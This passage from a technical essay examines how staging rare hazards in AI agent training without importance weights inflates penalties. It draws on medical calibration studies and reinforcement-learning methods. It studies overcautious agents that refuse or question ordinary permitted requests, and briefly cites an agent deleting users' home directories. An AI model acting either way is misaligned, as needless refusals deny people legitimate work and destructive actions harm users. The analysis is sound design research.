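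*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured this distortion in logistic regressions fitted to simulated patients, 1 per cent of whom had the disease. Balancing the training data made the typical model overstate the log-odds of disease by 4.5 or more. Elkan's Theorem 2 predicts an overstatement of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, because balancing multiplies the odds by 99. In real data on ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant, balancing inflated the odds about fourfold. The balanced models were no better at ranking patients by risk. Using them to treat every patient with a predicted risk above 30 per cent would have been worse than treating nobody, if unnecessary treatments are weighted at the rate that threshold implies.

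Uncorrected enrichment counts the same harm twice when a threshold that already reflects the costs is applied to an inflated score. As van den Goorbergh and colleagues explain, a doctor who treats at a risk of 10 per cent accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If the score comes from a model whose training data were balanced from a base rate of 1 per cent, a doctor using the same threshold accepts up to 9 × 99 = 891 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

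The same overestimate appears in larger studies. According to the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a team that built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases found that random resampling led to overestimated risks and generally didn't improve the ranking of patients. Weighting the classes has a similar effect, and *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) shows how to reverse it.

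The size of the distortion depends on the model. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two methods that combine many decision trees on five datasets. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.064 after copying rare examples, and 0.186 after discarding common ones. On the most imbalanced dataset, with 70 common examples for each rare one, discarding raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set that remained, about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the changed base rate.

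A detector's inflated scores do no harm if designers use them only to rank requests and choose the cut-off by experiment. If they want probabilities, they can recalibrate the detector by fitting a correction on data with realistic frequencies. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, this removed nearly all of the overestimate. Dividing the odds by k is simpler but less dependable. Liu found that it fails after SMOTE, a method that creates rare examples by blending existing ones, because the blends change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Staged hazards can have the same problem, so designers who use them should recalibrate on real requests.

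### Auditing the implied cost ratio

A reviewer can check for double counting with a short calculation.

1. Estimate k. Divide the odds of a hazard in the episodes that the agent actually learned from by the odds in deployment logs.
2. Read L from the reward. If holding back doesn't earn 0, divide the gap between the two actions in the hazard by the gap in the ordinary case. Use the values that remain after any clipping or normalisation.
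3. Multiply k by L, and by the enrichment factor of any detector that feeds the reward.
4. Ask the people responsible for the product whether they would accept that many needless refusals to prevent one disaster.

Reviewers should count the episodes in which the hazard appears instead of assuming the design worked as intended. In Jiang and colleagues' driving experiment, the uncorrected curriculum was supposed to favour difficult conditions, but it included less ice than sampling at the true rate did. They suggest that the algorithm selected ice-free tracks more often because more was at stake there. In this experiment k was below 1, so the training mix gave ice less weight than the true rate would have.

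In the running example, the product is 5,000. Few people have an opinion about a penalty of 5,000, but most can say at what risk they would want the agent to stop and ask. Decision curve analysis, a method from medicine, converts between the two. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. The odds at 20 per cent are 1 to 4, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same rule, *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* equates a threshold of 5 per cent with a ratio of 19. A product manager who wants the agent to stop at a 1 per cent risk has chosen a ratio of 99, and so should object to a penalty of 5,000.

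Decision curve analysis also provides a score, the net benefit. For the file-deletion agent, this is the number of sole copies saved minus the number of needless refusals multiplied by the odds at the chosen threshold. The usual formula then divides by the number of cases. The table shows the net benefit for the three groups of requests, with L = 100 and therefore odds of 1/100.

| Agent holds back on | Only copies saved | Needless refusals | Net benefit in deployment | Net benefit on an enriched test set |
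|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious requests | 58 | 1,000 | 48 | 2,890 |
| Suspicious and unclear requests | 97 | 40,000 | −303 | 4,450 |
| Everything | 100 | 100,000 | −900 | 4,000 |

In deployment, the best policy is to hold back only on the suspicious requests. The agent that counts the harm twice also holds back on the unclear ones, which is worse than never holding back. But that agent scores highest on a test set with the same enrichment as the training mix, so an audit that reuses the training scenarios will pass it. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes this point about medical studies that include every patient who fell ill but only a sample of those who didn't. In these studies, net benefit and other measures need weights that restore the proportions of the original population.

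### Is double counting harmless insurance?

The extra penalty leads to lost work, though someone might still prefer the cautious agent because a deletion might destroy something and a refusal won't. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the agent's position before it decides, so that a missed opportunity counts as a forgone benefit. By that measure, refusing to delete a disposable folder forfeits a benefit of 1, even though nothing visible goes wrong.

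For the unclear requests, the policy forgoes 39,000 deletions to save 39 archives, which are worth 3,900 at the designers' valuation. It would break even only if a lost archive were worth 1,000, ten times what they wrote in the reward. The designers may have reasons to give up more than the expected loss, such as risk aversion, but they can express those reasons by raising L, where a reviewer will see the number and can argue with it.

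The objection is more persuasive when holding back loses little value. If the agent asks a question instead of refusing, and each question loses a tenth of the value of the deletion, the total loss on the unclear requests drops to 3,900, which equals the value of the archives saved. But an agent that counts the harm once would already ask wherever the question was worth that loss, provided that the reward included it. With k = 50, the agent also asks about the 60,000 folders that look safe, which loses 6,000 and saves three archives worth 300 in total. Users who face that many pointless questions may also stop reading them, in which case asking saves even less.

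Enrichment also allocates extra caution badly, because the enrichment factor k reflects how rare a hazard is, not how serious it is. Suppose designers stage two hazards, each with odds of 1 to 20 in training. The lost archive has a penalty of 100 and deployment odds of 1 to 1,000. A lost set of folder icons has a penalty of 2 and deployment odds of 1 to 100,000. The enrichment factors are 50 and 5,000, so the effective penalties are 5,000 for the archive and 10,000 for the icons.

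## What is the case for restoring deployment frequencies?

The case for restoring deployment frequencies is that designers should separate how often a hazard occurs, which is a fact, from how bad it is compared with a needless refusal, which is a value judgement. They can do this by putting the frequency in the importance weights and the judgement in the reward. An engineer can then check the frequency against the logs, and a product owner can check the penalty against what customers want. With an uncorrected mix, they have only the product of k and L, which neither can check alone.

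Keeping frequencies and costs separate also makes changes easier. Take the earlier design with an uncorrected mix, where k = 50 and L = 2 give an effective penalty of 100. Suppose the company then turns on automatic backups, which make sole copies ten times rarer. The reward and training mix haven't changed, so retraining produces the same agent, although each ambiguous folder now carries about a tenth of the risk. Relative to the new odds, k is 500 and the effective penalty is 1,000. Designers who keep L = 100 and use importance weights only have to update the weights and retrain. With a classifier, they may not need to retrain, because they can apply the costs at decision time.

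The argument assumes that the algorithm applies the penalty L at the size the designers set. GRPO does not do this when each group has two outcomes, so restoring deployment frequencies in that case would cut the effective penalty to 1.

### Raising the rate of a rare event in simulation

Frank and colleagues developed their method, REASA, for events that occur with a small known probability ε whatever the agent does. In their simulator, the designer can change only that probability. If the designer raises it to ε̂, the weight is ε/ε̂ for a step on which the event occurs and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) for any other step.

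REASA estimates V(s), the total reward that a fixed policy can expect from state s onwards. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It simulates the event with probability ε̂(s) and records the reward and the next state.
2. It adjusts V(s) in proportion to w × (reward + γ × V(next state)) − V(s), where w is the weight and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards.
3. It updates a running average of how much the event contributes to the state's value, T(s), or of how much everything else contributes, U(s).
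4. It sets ε̂(s) to |T(s)| / (|T(s)| + |U(s)|), within limits that keep both kinds of step in the sample.

The sampling rate therefore adapts to each state. A computer network with no spare links gets many simulated failures, and one with plenty of spare links gets few. (When there are too many states to list, REASA uses a single rate for all of them.)

In the file-deletion example with L = 99, an agent that always deletes loses 99/1001 of average reward to hazards and gains 1000/1001 from ordinary requests. The rule in step 4 therefore makes hazards 99 of every 1,099 samples, an enrichment factor of 99, equal to L. After weighting, each hazard contributes −1.1 to the estimate and each ordinary request +1.1, so no single episode can change the estimate much. The variance is about 25 times lower than at deployment frequencies. With an enrichment factor of k = 50, it is still about 22 times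 lower, so the exact rate matters little.

Frank and colleagues tested REASA on small random environments in which the rare event had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of about 10,000, against about 1 for an ordinary step. They compared it with TD(λ), a standard method that sampled the event at its natural rate. They gave TD(λ) 2,300 real steps for each step of REASA, enough for a 90 per cent chance that the event would occur at least once. REASA still had the lower error. It also nearly matched an older algorithm that requires full knowledge and control of the simulator's probabilities.

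Their larger test was a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A simple policy built a tree of nine links, so any failure cut some cities off, and undelivered traffic cost far more than delivered traffic earned. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days. Frank and colleagues put the daily chance of at least one failure at 0.00896, although nine links failing at that rate would give about 0.006. REASA raised the chance to 0.155, an enrichment factor of roughly 20 or 30 depending on which figure is right. REASA's estimate settled quickly, while TD(λ) was slow and erratic but reached the same value on longer runs. This agreement means that the extra failures changed the speed of learning without changing the final estimate.

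### Learning the policy at the same time

REASA only evaluates a fixed policy. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) improves the policy and the sampling distribution together. After each simulated episode, it updates the policy using importance weights, then shifts the sampling distribution to make the next updates less noisy. The designer does not need to know in advance which rare events matter. A poor sampling distribution slows learning but, according to the convergence proof, does not prevent it.

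A test of the OFFER method used a modified version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 1 per cent of episodes, the landscape shifted sideways and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. OFFER learned to sample these rare episodes about 80 per cent of the time when the agent could see which kind of episode it was in, and about 90 per cent when it couldn't. An agent trained at the natural rate improved on ordinary episodes but learned almost nothing about the rare ones, which dominated the total penalty.

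The version with the hidden event more closely resembles an ambiguous request. Sampling the event 90 per cent of the time makes k about 900, and the penalties are already 1,000 times as large. Without weights, the rare episodes would have counted about 900,000 times as much as equally frequent ordinary ones. OFFER uses weights, so it still maximises the average return at the true rate. Ciosek and Whiteson contrast this with methods that aim for a risk-averse policy.

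*FIRE* adapts REASA's weights to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and improves the policy as the estimates improve. The paper proves that the method converges to the best policy for the true failure rate. The method is meant to address the risk that an ordinary learner encounters too few server failures and estimates that backups aren't worth their storage cost. The paper reports lower costs when servers fail, but keeping needless backups could also lower those costs. It also includes a procedure for serving users with different risk tolerances without training a separate policy for each. Keeping frequencies and values separate should allow this kind of flexibility.

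All three papers mainly compare corrected enrichment with training at the natural rate. They are good evidence that corrected enrichment works better, but they don't test it against uncorrected enrichment.

### Harms that the agent causes

A link fails or a gust of wind blows regardless of what the agent does. *FIRE* gives the operator slightly more influence, because the operator's choices affect how much harm a failure does but not whether it happens. In the file-deletion example, the agent likewise decides whether to delete the files but does not affect whether they are someone's only copy.

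In the case of the deleted home directories, the agent caused the failure by redefining the variable, so the simulator has no rate of outside failures to raise. Designers can instead create situations where the mistake is likely, such as a task that needs a temporary folder, and weight them by how often they occur in real use, while leaving the agent free to make the mistake or avoid it.

Designers could also force the mistake and weight it by how likely the agent was to make it on its own. Frank and colleagues mention earlier work that uses such weights to evaluate one policy from the behaviour of another. If the agent makes the mistake in 1 run in 10,000 and the designers force it in 1 in 100, the weight is 0.01. If training then makes the mistake ten times rarer, the weight must fall to 0.001. The claim that frequencies are facts is weaker here, because training changes how often the agent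 causes harm.

### Redrawing the hidden conditions

Jiang and colleagues restore deployment frequencies without importance weights. They start from a curriculum, an automatic rule for choosing training levels. Their rule favours levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. Such a rule can also change how often ice appears, which could produce the overly pessimistic driver described earlier.

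One remedy is to let the curriculum choose everything except the hidden condition, and to draw that at its true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It fixes the frequencies but gives up extra practice on ice. Their own method, SAMPLR, keeps the practice:

1. The curriculum chooses a level, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. The agent drives on it and builds up a history of observations and actions.
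3. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely each hidden condition would be, given that history, if ice occurred at its true rate.
4. It draws a condition from those probabilities and simulates the agent's chosen action there.
5. The agent learns from the simulated result, and the drive continues on the original level.

In the file-deletion example, suppose that a search for backups finds nothing for every only copy and for 5 per cent of disposable folders. An empty search then multiplies the odds that a folder is an only copy by 20. In the enriched mix, the odds rise from 1 to 20 to 20 to 20, so half of the folders for which the search finds nothing are only copies. At deployment frequencies, the odds rise from 1 to 1,000 to 20 to 1,000, so about 2 per cent are. SAMPLR would let the agent practise on many such folders but would make a deletion destructive only about 2 per cent of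 the time.

If the agent sees nothing informative before it deletes, SAMPLR draws the outcome at the original odds of 1 to 1000, so hazards become scarce again. Importance weights suit that case better, because the agent still experiences all the staged hazards.

Jiang and colleagues' fruit task has a similar structure. The hidden condition affects only the final reward, so SAMPLR and naive grounding are equivalent there. The task is hard because the agent must cross as many as eight rooms to reach the fruit, kicking open the locked doors between them. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels plateaued at an average return of about 1.0, while the best policy earns 3.0. The grounded curriculum kept the fruit's true odds while increasing the number of rooms, and its agents solved more complex layouts.

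Jiang and colleagues tested the full method in the driving experiment. Any tile of a racetrack could have black ice on it. The agent could not see the ice, and could not brake or accelerate on it. The proportion of icy tiles varied between tracks and averaged about 6 per cent. After training, they tested the agents on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

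| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels at true rates | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR beat the uncorrected curriculum by 616 to 543 at true ice rates, with standard errors of 6 and 21, and by 195 to 43 with ice on 40 per cent of the tiles. The comparison with naive grounding may be more informative, because both methods correct the frequencies but only SAMPLR gives extra practice on ice. SAMPLR did almost as well as naive grounding at true rates and much better on very icy tracks. An agent can do well on both because it can infer from experience which kind of track it is on. If it has skidded on four of the first ten tiles, the chance of ice on the next one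 rises from about 6 to 19 per cent under the true distribution.

The experiment doesn't show that oversampling hazards makes an agent overcautious, because no agent in it trained on too much ice without correction. The uncorrected curriculum exposed its agent to less ice than the other methods did, so its poor scores more likely reflect too little preparation for ice than too much caution about it. Those scores do support correcting a distorted mix, but SAMPLR had ideal conditions, with a second simulator that could copy the exact state of the first and calculate the exact probabilities.

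### When nobody knows the true frequency

All of these methods need the deployment frequency. Frank and colleagues expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice. Jiang and colleagues, however, say designers often know it from past data or from the rules of the task, as in a game of chance, and can otherwise estimate it from samples during training.

If the estimated odds of a hazard are wrong, the penalty is in effect multiplied by the assumed odds divided by the true odds. If designers assume odds of 1 to 1,000 and the true odds are 1 to 3,000, the agent acts as if the penalty were three times its actual size. If the true odds are 3 to 1,000, it acts as if the penalty were a third of its actual size, which is probably the worse mistake. Leaving the training mix uncorrected also amounts to assuming odds, in this example 1 to 20, which is 50 times too high if the true odds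 are 1 to 1,000.

Designers don't need to be certain about the frequency either. Expected cost is proportional to the probability of the hazard, so designers who care only about the average outcome can use the average of the probabilities they consider plausible. If 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000 seem equally likely, the average is about 1 in 550. Logs help to narrow the range. If 3,000 logged requests contain no hazard, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

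Restoring deployment frequencies works less well when the frequency differs between users or changes quickly. Files that exist nowhere else may be common on a photographer's laptop and almost absent from a server that rebuilds its files every night. An attacker can also deliberately make a rare situation common, which no one could predict from past logs.

### Evidence from medical risk models

Medical statisticians have compared true and altered frequencies more thoroughly than anyone else. Their models predict the risk of illness or death. Few patients have the outcome, so many developers balance the training data, which means enriching it to odds of 1 to 1 without correcting for the change.

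Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated 2,000 training sets for each of 24 situations, which differed in sample size, number of predictors and the share of patients with the outcome. Risk was overstated less for more common outcomes than for the 1 per cent outcome described above. The overstatement was at least 2.1 in log-odds when 10 per cent of patients had the outcome and at least 0.7 when 30 per cent did.

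Their data on ovarian tumours also show why developers find balancing attractive. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the original model caught 31 per cent of malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96 per cent of benign ones. Balanced models caught roughly 70 to 75 per cent of malignant tumours and cleared about three quarters of benign ones. But lowering the original model's threshold to 0.19 gave similar results without inflating the predicted risks.

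*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) extended the simulations to more flexible models. The study tested each of six learning algorithms with four ways of balancing the data and with no balancing. On average, no balanced model gave more accurate probabilities than the models trained without balancing. In real data from 34,098 intensive-care patients, every form of balancing made the models overestimate risk.

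They found some exceptions. Balancing improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients when only 2 per cent had the outcome. Random forests trained on copied cases still predicted probabilities accurately in many of the simulations, though not in the intensive-care data. Shifting all the predictions by a constant removed the average error but often left other distortions.

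Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested balancing on ten real datasets with 605,842 patients, keeping everything else about each model the same. Balancing lowered the typical ranking score by 0.002 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. The next table gives some of their results for balancing by discarding common cases. Its last column gives the overstatement predicted by Elkan's Theorem 2.

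| Task and model | Share with outcome | Ranking score, original → balanced | Brier score, original → balanced | Log-odds overstated by | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | 0.83 → 0.83 | 0.027 → 0.184 | 3.42 | 3.18 |
| Reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.098 → 0.183 | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.089 → 0.212 | 2.12 | 2.08 |
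| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.034 → 0.155 | 3.16 | 3.03 |
| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 1.8% | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.016 → 0.118 | 3.66 | 3.97 |

The formula predicts the distortion well, which suggests designers could largely reverse it by dividing the odds by k. The effect of copying rare cases is less predictable. For death within 48 hours, copying overstated the log-odds by only 0.91, so dividing by the full k would make the predictions far too low. The random forest in the last row overstated the log-odds by 2.73 even when trained on the original data, so training on true frequencies doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. It was also the only model that clearly ranked patients better after balancing. Andersen and colleagues balanced every dataset at a 1 to 1 ratio, and suggest a milder ratio such as 1 to 4 might do less damage.

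*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* supports correcting predictions after resampling. In its simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, models trained on balanced data gave very poor probability estimates, and a built-in correction generally improved them.

Researchers still balance their training data. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, lists balancing among the methodological problems it found. One of the suicide models in the review gave people who died 124 times the weight of those who didn't. Such a weight turns a true risk of 1 in 125 into a prediction of 50 per cent. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study from Vietnam, models overstated the odds of death by a factor of about 3 to 7, which the paper attributes to heavy balancing. The test set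 contained only 13 deaths, so those factors are rough.

The medical results apply most directly to a hazard detector, which also outputs a probability. They are weaker evidence on whether staging new hazards helps an agent learn, because the studies only rebalanced a fixed set of patients.

### Noisy weights and partial correction

Importance weights can make learning noisy when an event can happen at any step and the algorithm multiplies the weights from each step together. The file-deletion example avoids this problem because each episode gets only one weight, which never exceeds 1.05. But suppose an episode has 100 steps and the designers raise the chance of the event from 0.1 to 5 per cent per step. In deployment, about 90 per cent of episodes would pass without the event. In training, only about one in 170 would, and each would have a weight of about 153, so what the agent learns about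 normal conditions would depend on those few episodes. Frank and colleagues can avoid multiplying the weights in this way because they assume that the agent can always tell rare-event states from normal ones.

A common compromise is the partial correction introduced earlier. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) gives a stored step i the weight

w(i) = [(1/N) × (1/P(i))]^β,

where N is the number of stored steps and P(i) is the probability of drawing step i. With β = 1 the weights fully undo the uneven sampling, and with β = 0 they do nothing. The method then divides all the weights by the largest, so that they can only shrink an update. *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) describes β as a way to smooth out the high variance that the weights cause.

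The same exponent works on a training mix. Full correction gives a hazard 1/k times the weight of an ordinary request, so partial correction gives it (1/k)^β times the weight. The odds that the agent learns from are therefore

training odds × k^(−β) = (k × deployment odds) × k^(−β) = k^(1−β) × deployment odds.

The leftover multiplier on the penalty is k^(1−β). For k = 50 and β = 0.5, it is √50, the earlier figure of about 7. The table shows other values of β for k = 50 and L = 100.

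| β | Leftover multiplier | Effective penalty | Agent holds back from a true risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| 0.25 | 18.8 | 1,880 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 707 | 0.14% |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 266 | 0.37% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 148 | 0.67% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.99% |

*Prioritized Experience Replay* starts with partial correction and raises β to 1, which is full correction, by the end of training. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same schedule in work on language models and models that also process images. The schedule leaves some bias early on, when the agent's estimates are poor, and removes it later. But if hazard training stops at β = 0.9, the penalty is still about 50 per cent too large. An agent that learns to avoid deleting while β is low may also make too few deletions afterwards to discover that most of them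 are safe.

Designers could also stop at a β below 1 to keep some extra caution, but that caution would still depend on how rare a hazard is, not how harmful. In the earlier example with two hazards, β = 0.5 lowers the effective penalties to about 707 for the lost archive and 141 for the lost folder icons. The archive now matters more than the icons, as it should, but the icons still count about 70 times as much as the designers intended.

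## What is the case for leaving the bias in?

Designers who leave enrichment uncorrected can defend it in four ways. The written reward may understate the harm, the agent has to encounter hazards to learn about them, an average doesn't show how bad the worst cases are, and nobody may know the true frequencies. These are good reasons for more caution or more practice, but they rarely justify the amount of caution a training mix happens to produce.

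### The reward may understate the harm

Designers can easily set a penalty too low. When they estimate the cost of a lost archive, for example, they may count the hours needed to rebuild it but forget lost customers or lawsuits. Even a well-chosen penalty may not have its intended effect in training, because GRPO's normalisation can cancel it and clipping can cap it. In these cases, the enriched mix makes the model more cautious than the reward alone would, and adding importance weights removes that extra caution.

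But if the training mix has to encode the cost, designers should choose it as carefully as a penalty. A k of 50 may only reflect how many hazards the team had time to stage. Suppose the reward has L = 100 and the designers conclude that a lost archive is as bad as 300 needless refusals, so they need a k of 3. Sampling hazards at three times their natural odds would give only about 30 in 10,000 episodes, which is too few to learn much from. They can instead keep the training odds at 1 to 20 and give each hazard 3/50, or 0.06, of the weight of an ordinary request. The agent then trains on 476 hazards and learns a penalty of 300.

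If the algorithm ignores the size of the penalty, k has to account for the whole ratio. If losing an archive is as bad as 100 refusals, the training odds then need to be 1 to 10.

The argument is weakest when designers suspect that the reward omits something but can't say what, because the enrichment factor is unrelated to the omission. Raising L by a guess is just as arbitrary, but the adjustment is visible.

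### The agent has to see hazards to learn from them

An agent can't learn to handle a situation it never meets. This is a reason to oversample hazards, but not to leave the bias in, because importance weights correct the bias without reducing the number of hazards the agent meets in training.

The weights cancel the effect of the training mix, so the average update is the same as at deployment frequencies and only the noise around it changes. Reducing that noise matters because a developer releases the result of one finite run, not an average over many. If a hazard occurs in one request in a million, a run of 100,000 episodes sampled at deployment frequencies will probably not include it.

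| Design | Hazards in a run | Combined weight of those hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Natural rate | None in 90% of runs, usually one in the rest | 0, or usually 1 |
| Hazards in 1% of episodes, with weights | About 1,000 | About 0.1 |
| Hazards in 1% of episodes, without weights | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

Training at the natural rate gives the hazard the correct combined weight of 0.1 on average, but not in any single run. In nine runs out of ten, the agent trains as if the hazard didn't exist, and in most of the others the hazard counts ten times too heavily. With oversampling and weights to correct for it, the combined weight is close to 0.1 in practically every run.

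A stronger argument for leaving the bias in is that it can speed up learning. If the correction keeps the average update the same as it would be without oversampling, the agent learns to handle the hazard no faster on average. Steering on ice takes skill, and a thousand icy episodes with a combined weight of a tenth of an episode may not teach it before training ends. Without the correction, those episodes produce much larger updates.

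Designers can get the practice without the bias by treating skill and caution separately. If the agent can recognise a hazard and the model has enough capacity, the training mix doesn't change the best way to handle that hazard. So designers can leave recognisable hazards at full weight, where the agent learns what to do, and apply importance weights to ambiguous requests, where it learns how much risk to accept. They could also train without weights first and introduce them later, as prioritised replay does.

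### Risk aversion and the worst outcomes

Maximising the average means accepting a small chance of disaster in exchange for enough small gains. Designers may not want to do that, especially if one mistake could ruin a user. A common way to express this preference is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Setting α = 5% averages over the worst twentieth of episodes, and α = 100% gives the ordinary average.

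CVaR also has a second definition, called its dual form, which looks much like enrichment. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, state it for costs. For rewards, it is

CVaR = the lowest possible value of Σ p(i) × w(i) × R(i),

where p(i) is the probability of outcome i, R(i) is its reward, and w(i) is a weight. Every weight must lie between 0 and 1/α, and the weights must average 1, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. In the words of *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the probability of any outcome can rise by a factor of at most 1/α.

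The two definitions agree because an adversary who wants the lowest possible average gives the maximum weight, 1/α, to the worst outcome, then to the next worst, and so on. This uses up all the probability once the worst fraction α is covered, so everything else gets a weight of zero. The result is the average of the worst α.

If hazards make up 1 per cent of requests and α is 5 per cent, the largest weight is 20, so the hazard share can rise to at most 20 per cent, equivalent to enrichment with a k of about 25. In the file-deletion example, the hazard share for an agent that always deletes rises from 1 in 1,001 to about 2 per cent. With L = 99, the agent's CVaR is about −1.0, compared with an average of +0.90. Holding back always earns 0, so a designer who cares about the worst 5 per cent of outcomes would prefer it.

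One can find the α at which CVaR matches a given mix. Enriching hazards by a factor of 50 raises their share to 1 in 21, and CVaR would raise it to the same level for the always-delete agent at an α of about 2.1 per cent. So uncorrected enrichment might seem to be a simple form of risk aversion.

CVaR and enrichment stop matching when the policy changes, because CVaR gives more weight to whichever outcomes are worst for the current policy, while enrichment keeps giving more weight to the situations that designers labelled as hazards. Suppose the disk is almost full in 2 per cent of ordinary requests, and holding back in those cases crashes a running job, for a loss of 10. All requests look alike to the agent.

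| Policy | Average in deployment | CVaR at 5% | Average with only copies enriched 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always delete | 0.90 | −1.0 | −3.76 |
| Always hold back | −0.20 | −4.0 | −0.19 |

The worst outcomes are lost archives for an agent that always deletes and crashed jobs for one that always holds back. CVaR, which counts both, favours deleting, as does the ordinary average. Enrichment favours holding back, because nobody labelled the full disk as a hazard. On these figures, the enriched agent is averse only to losing archives, so it is not risk-averse in any useful sense.

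Whether designers should be risk-averse depends on who bears the losses and whether those losses are independent. A company that handles millions of independent requests will lose close to the expected number of archives, so the worst 5 per cent of episodes are a poor guide to its total loss. But the user who lost a thesis bears that whole loss, and the company's losses won't average out if a single flaw deletes thousands of archives on the same day.

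### Training on the worst cases

A designer might try to maximise CVaR by running ordinary training on the worst 5 per cent of episodes and discarding the rest. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, show that this is wrong, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. The membership of the worst 5 per cent changes as the policy changes, and the update has to allow for that. Their formula does so by subtracting a specific baseline from each reward:

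CVaR gradient = average over the worst α of [(R − v) × the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions],

where R is the episode's total reward and v is the reward at the edge of the worst α. An episode right at the edge contributes nothing, while a much worse one contributes a lot.

They tested the method on the video game Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. This scoring rewards players who let the blocks pile up while they wait for a large clearance. With α = 5%, the agent scored higher in its worst games but lower on average. It learned to avoid deep wells, which are narrow gaps that earn many points if the right piece arrives but otherwise raise the pile dangerously.

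Learning only from the worst cases wastes most of the data. When Tamar and colleagues set α to 1 per cent and used 200 games per update, each update depended on about two games. Oversampling bad games and correcting with importance weights made the agent learn more than twice as fast.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, built a fuller version of this idea. They prove that drawing episodes directly from the worst α, and weighting them correctly, cuts the variance of the update to at most α times its former value. With α = 5%, that is a reduction of at least 20-fold. Real samplers can only approximate this, because nobody knows in advance which conditions will produce the worst episodes. Their method, CeSoR, therefore learns them during training:

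1. It draws most episodes from an adjustable distribution of conditions and the rest, usually 20 per cent, from the original distribution.
2. It finds the episodes with the lowest rewards and shifts the adjustable distribution towards the conditions that produced them.
3. It gives each oversampled episode an importance weight.
4. It updates the policy using a CVaR gradient, starting with α = 100% and lowering it gradually to the target.

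The gradual start solves a problem called blindness to success. In one test, an agent crosses a maze to a goal worth 16 points. A short path passes a zone where a guard is on duty 20 per cent of the time and, when on duty, takes 32 points on average, so the expected loss is 6.4 points. The short path is better on average, but in the worst 5 per cent of crossings the guard takes about 76 points. An agent judged on those cases should therefore take the long path. Up to half of the training episodes took the long path, but the standard CVaR method never learned to choose it because none of those episodes was among the worst 5 per cent. In most of the worst episodes, the agent never reached the goal and received the same reward, so R − v was zero and learning stopped.

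CeSoR's agent learned to take the long path, which avoids the guard. The guard's penalty then no longer affected the reward, so the sampler drifted back to the original conditions. A fixed enrichment factor would have kept oversampling guards with high penalties.

The other tests were closer to practical problems. In a driving game, the agent followed an erratic car that braked hard in 0.2 per cent of its decisions. CeSoR's cost in the worst 1 per cent of episodes was 28 per cent lower than the other methods', and its agent avoided the ordinary agent's rare collisions. In a simulated computing service, sudden peaks in demand came about once every three days. The ordinary agent, which was trained for the average, normally ran four servers. The standard CVaR agent ran eight at all times, and CeSoR ran five and added more during a peak. In the worst 1 per cent of hours, CeSoR's cost was 44 per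 cent below the ordinary agent's and 17 per cent below the standard CVaR agent's. Its average cost was only 7 per cent above the ordinary agent's.

These results favour separating the two jobs, using sampling to find the bad cases and an explicit measure to set how much they count. But the separation in CeSoR isn't complete. For stability, Greenberg and colleagues limit every weight to between 1/5 and 5. An episode that the sampler draws 50 times too often should have a weight of 0.02, but it gets 0.2 and so counts ten times as much as it should. This could matter for the maze, where the agent took the short path when they kept the gradual start but removed the sampler. With exact weights, the sampler wouldn't change the average update, so the difference must come from lower noise, leftover enrichment, or both. The experiment can't separate these effects, so some of CeSoR's caution may come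 from uncorrected bias.

### Unknown, shifting and hostile frequencies

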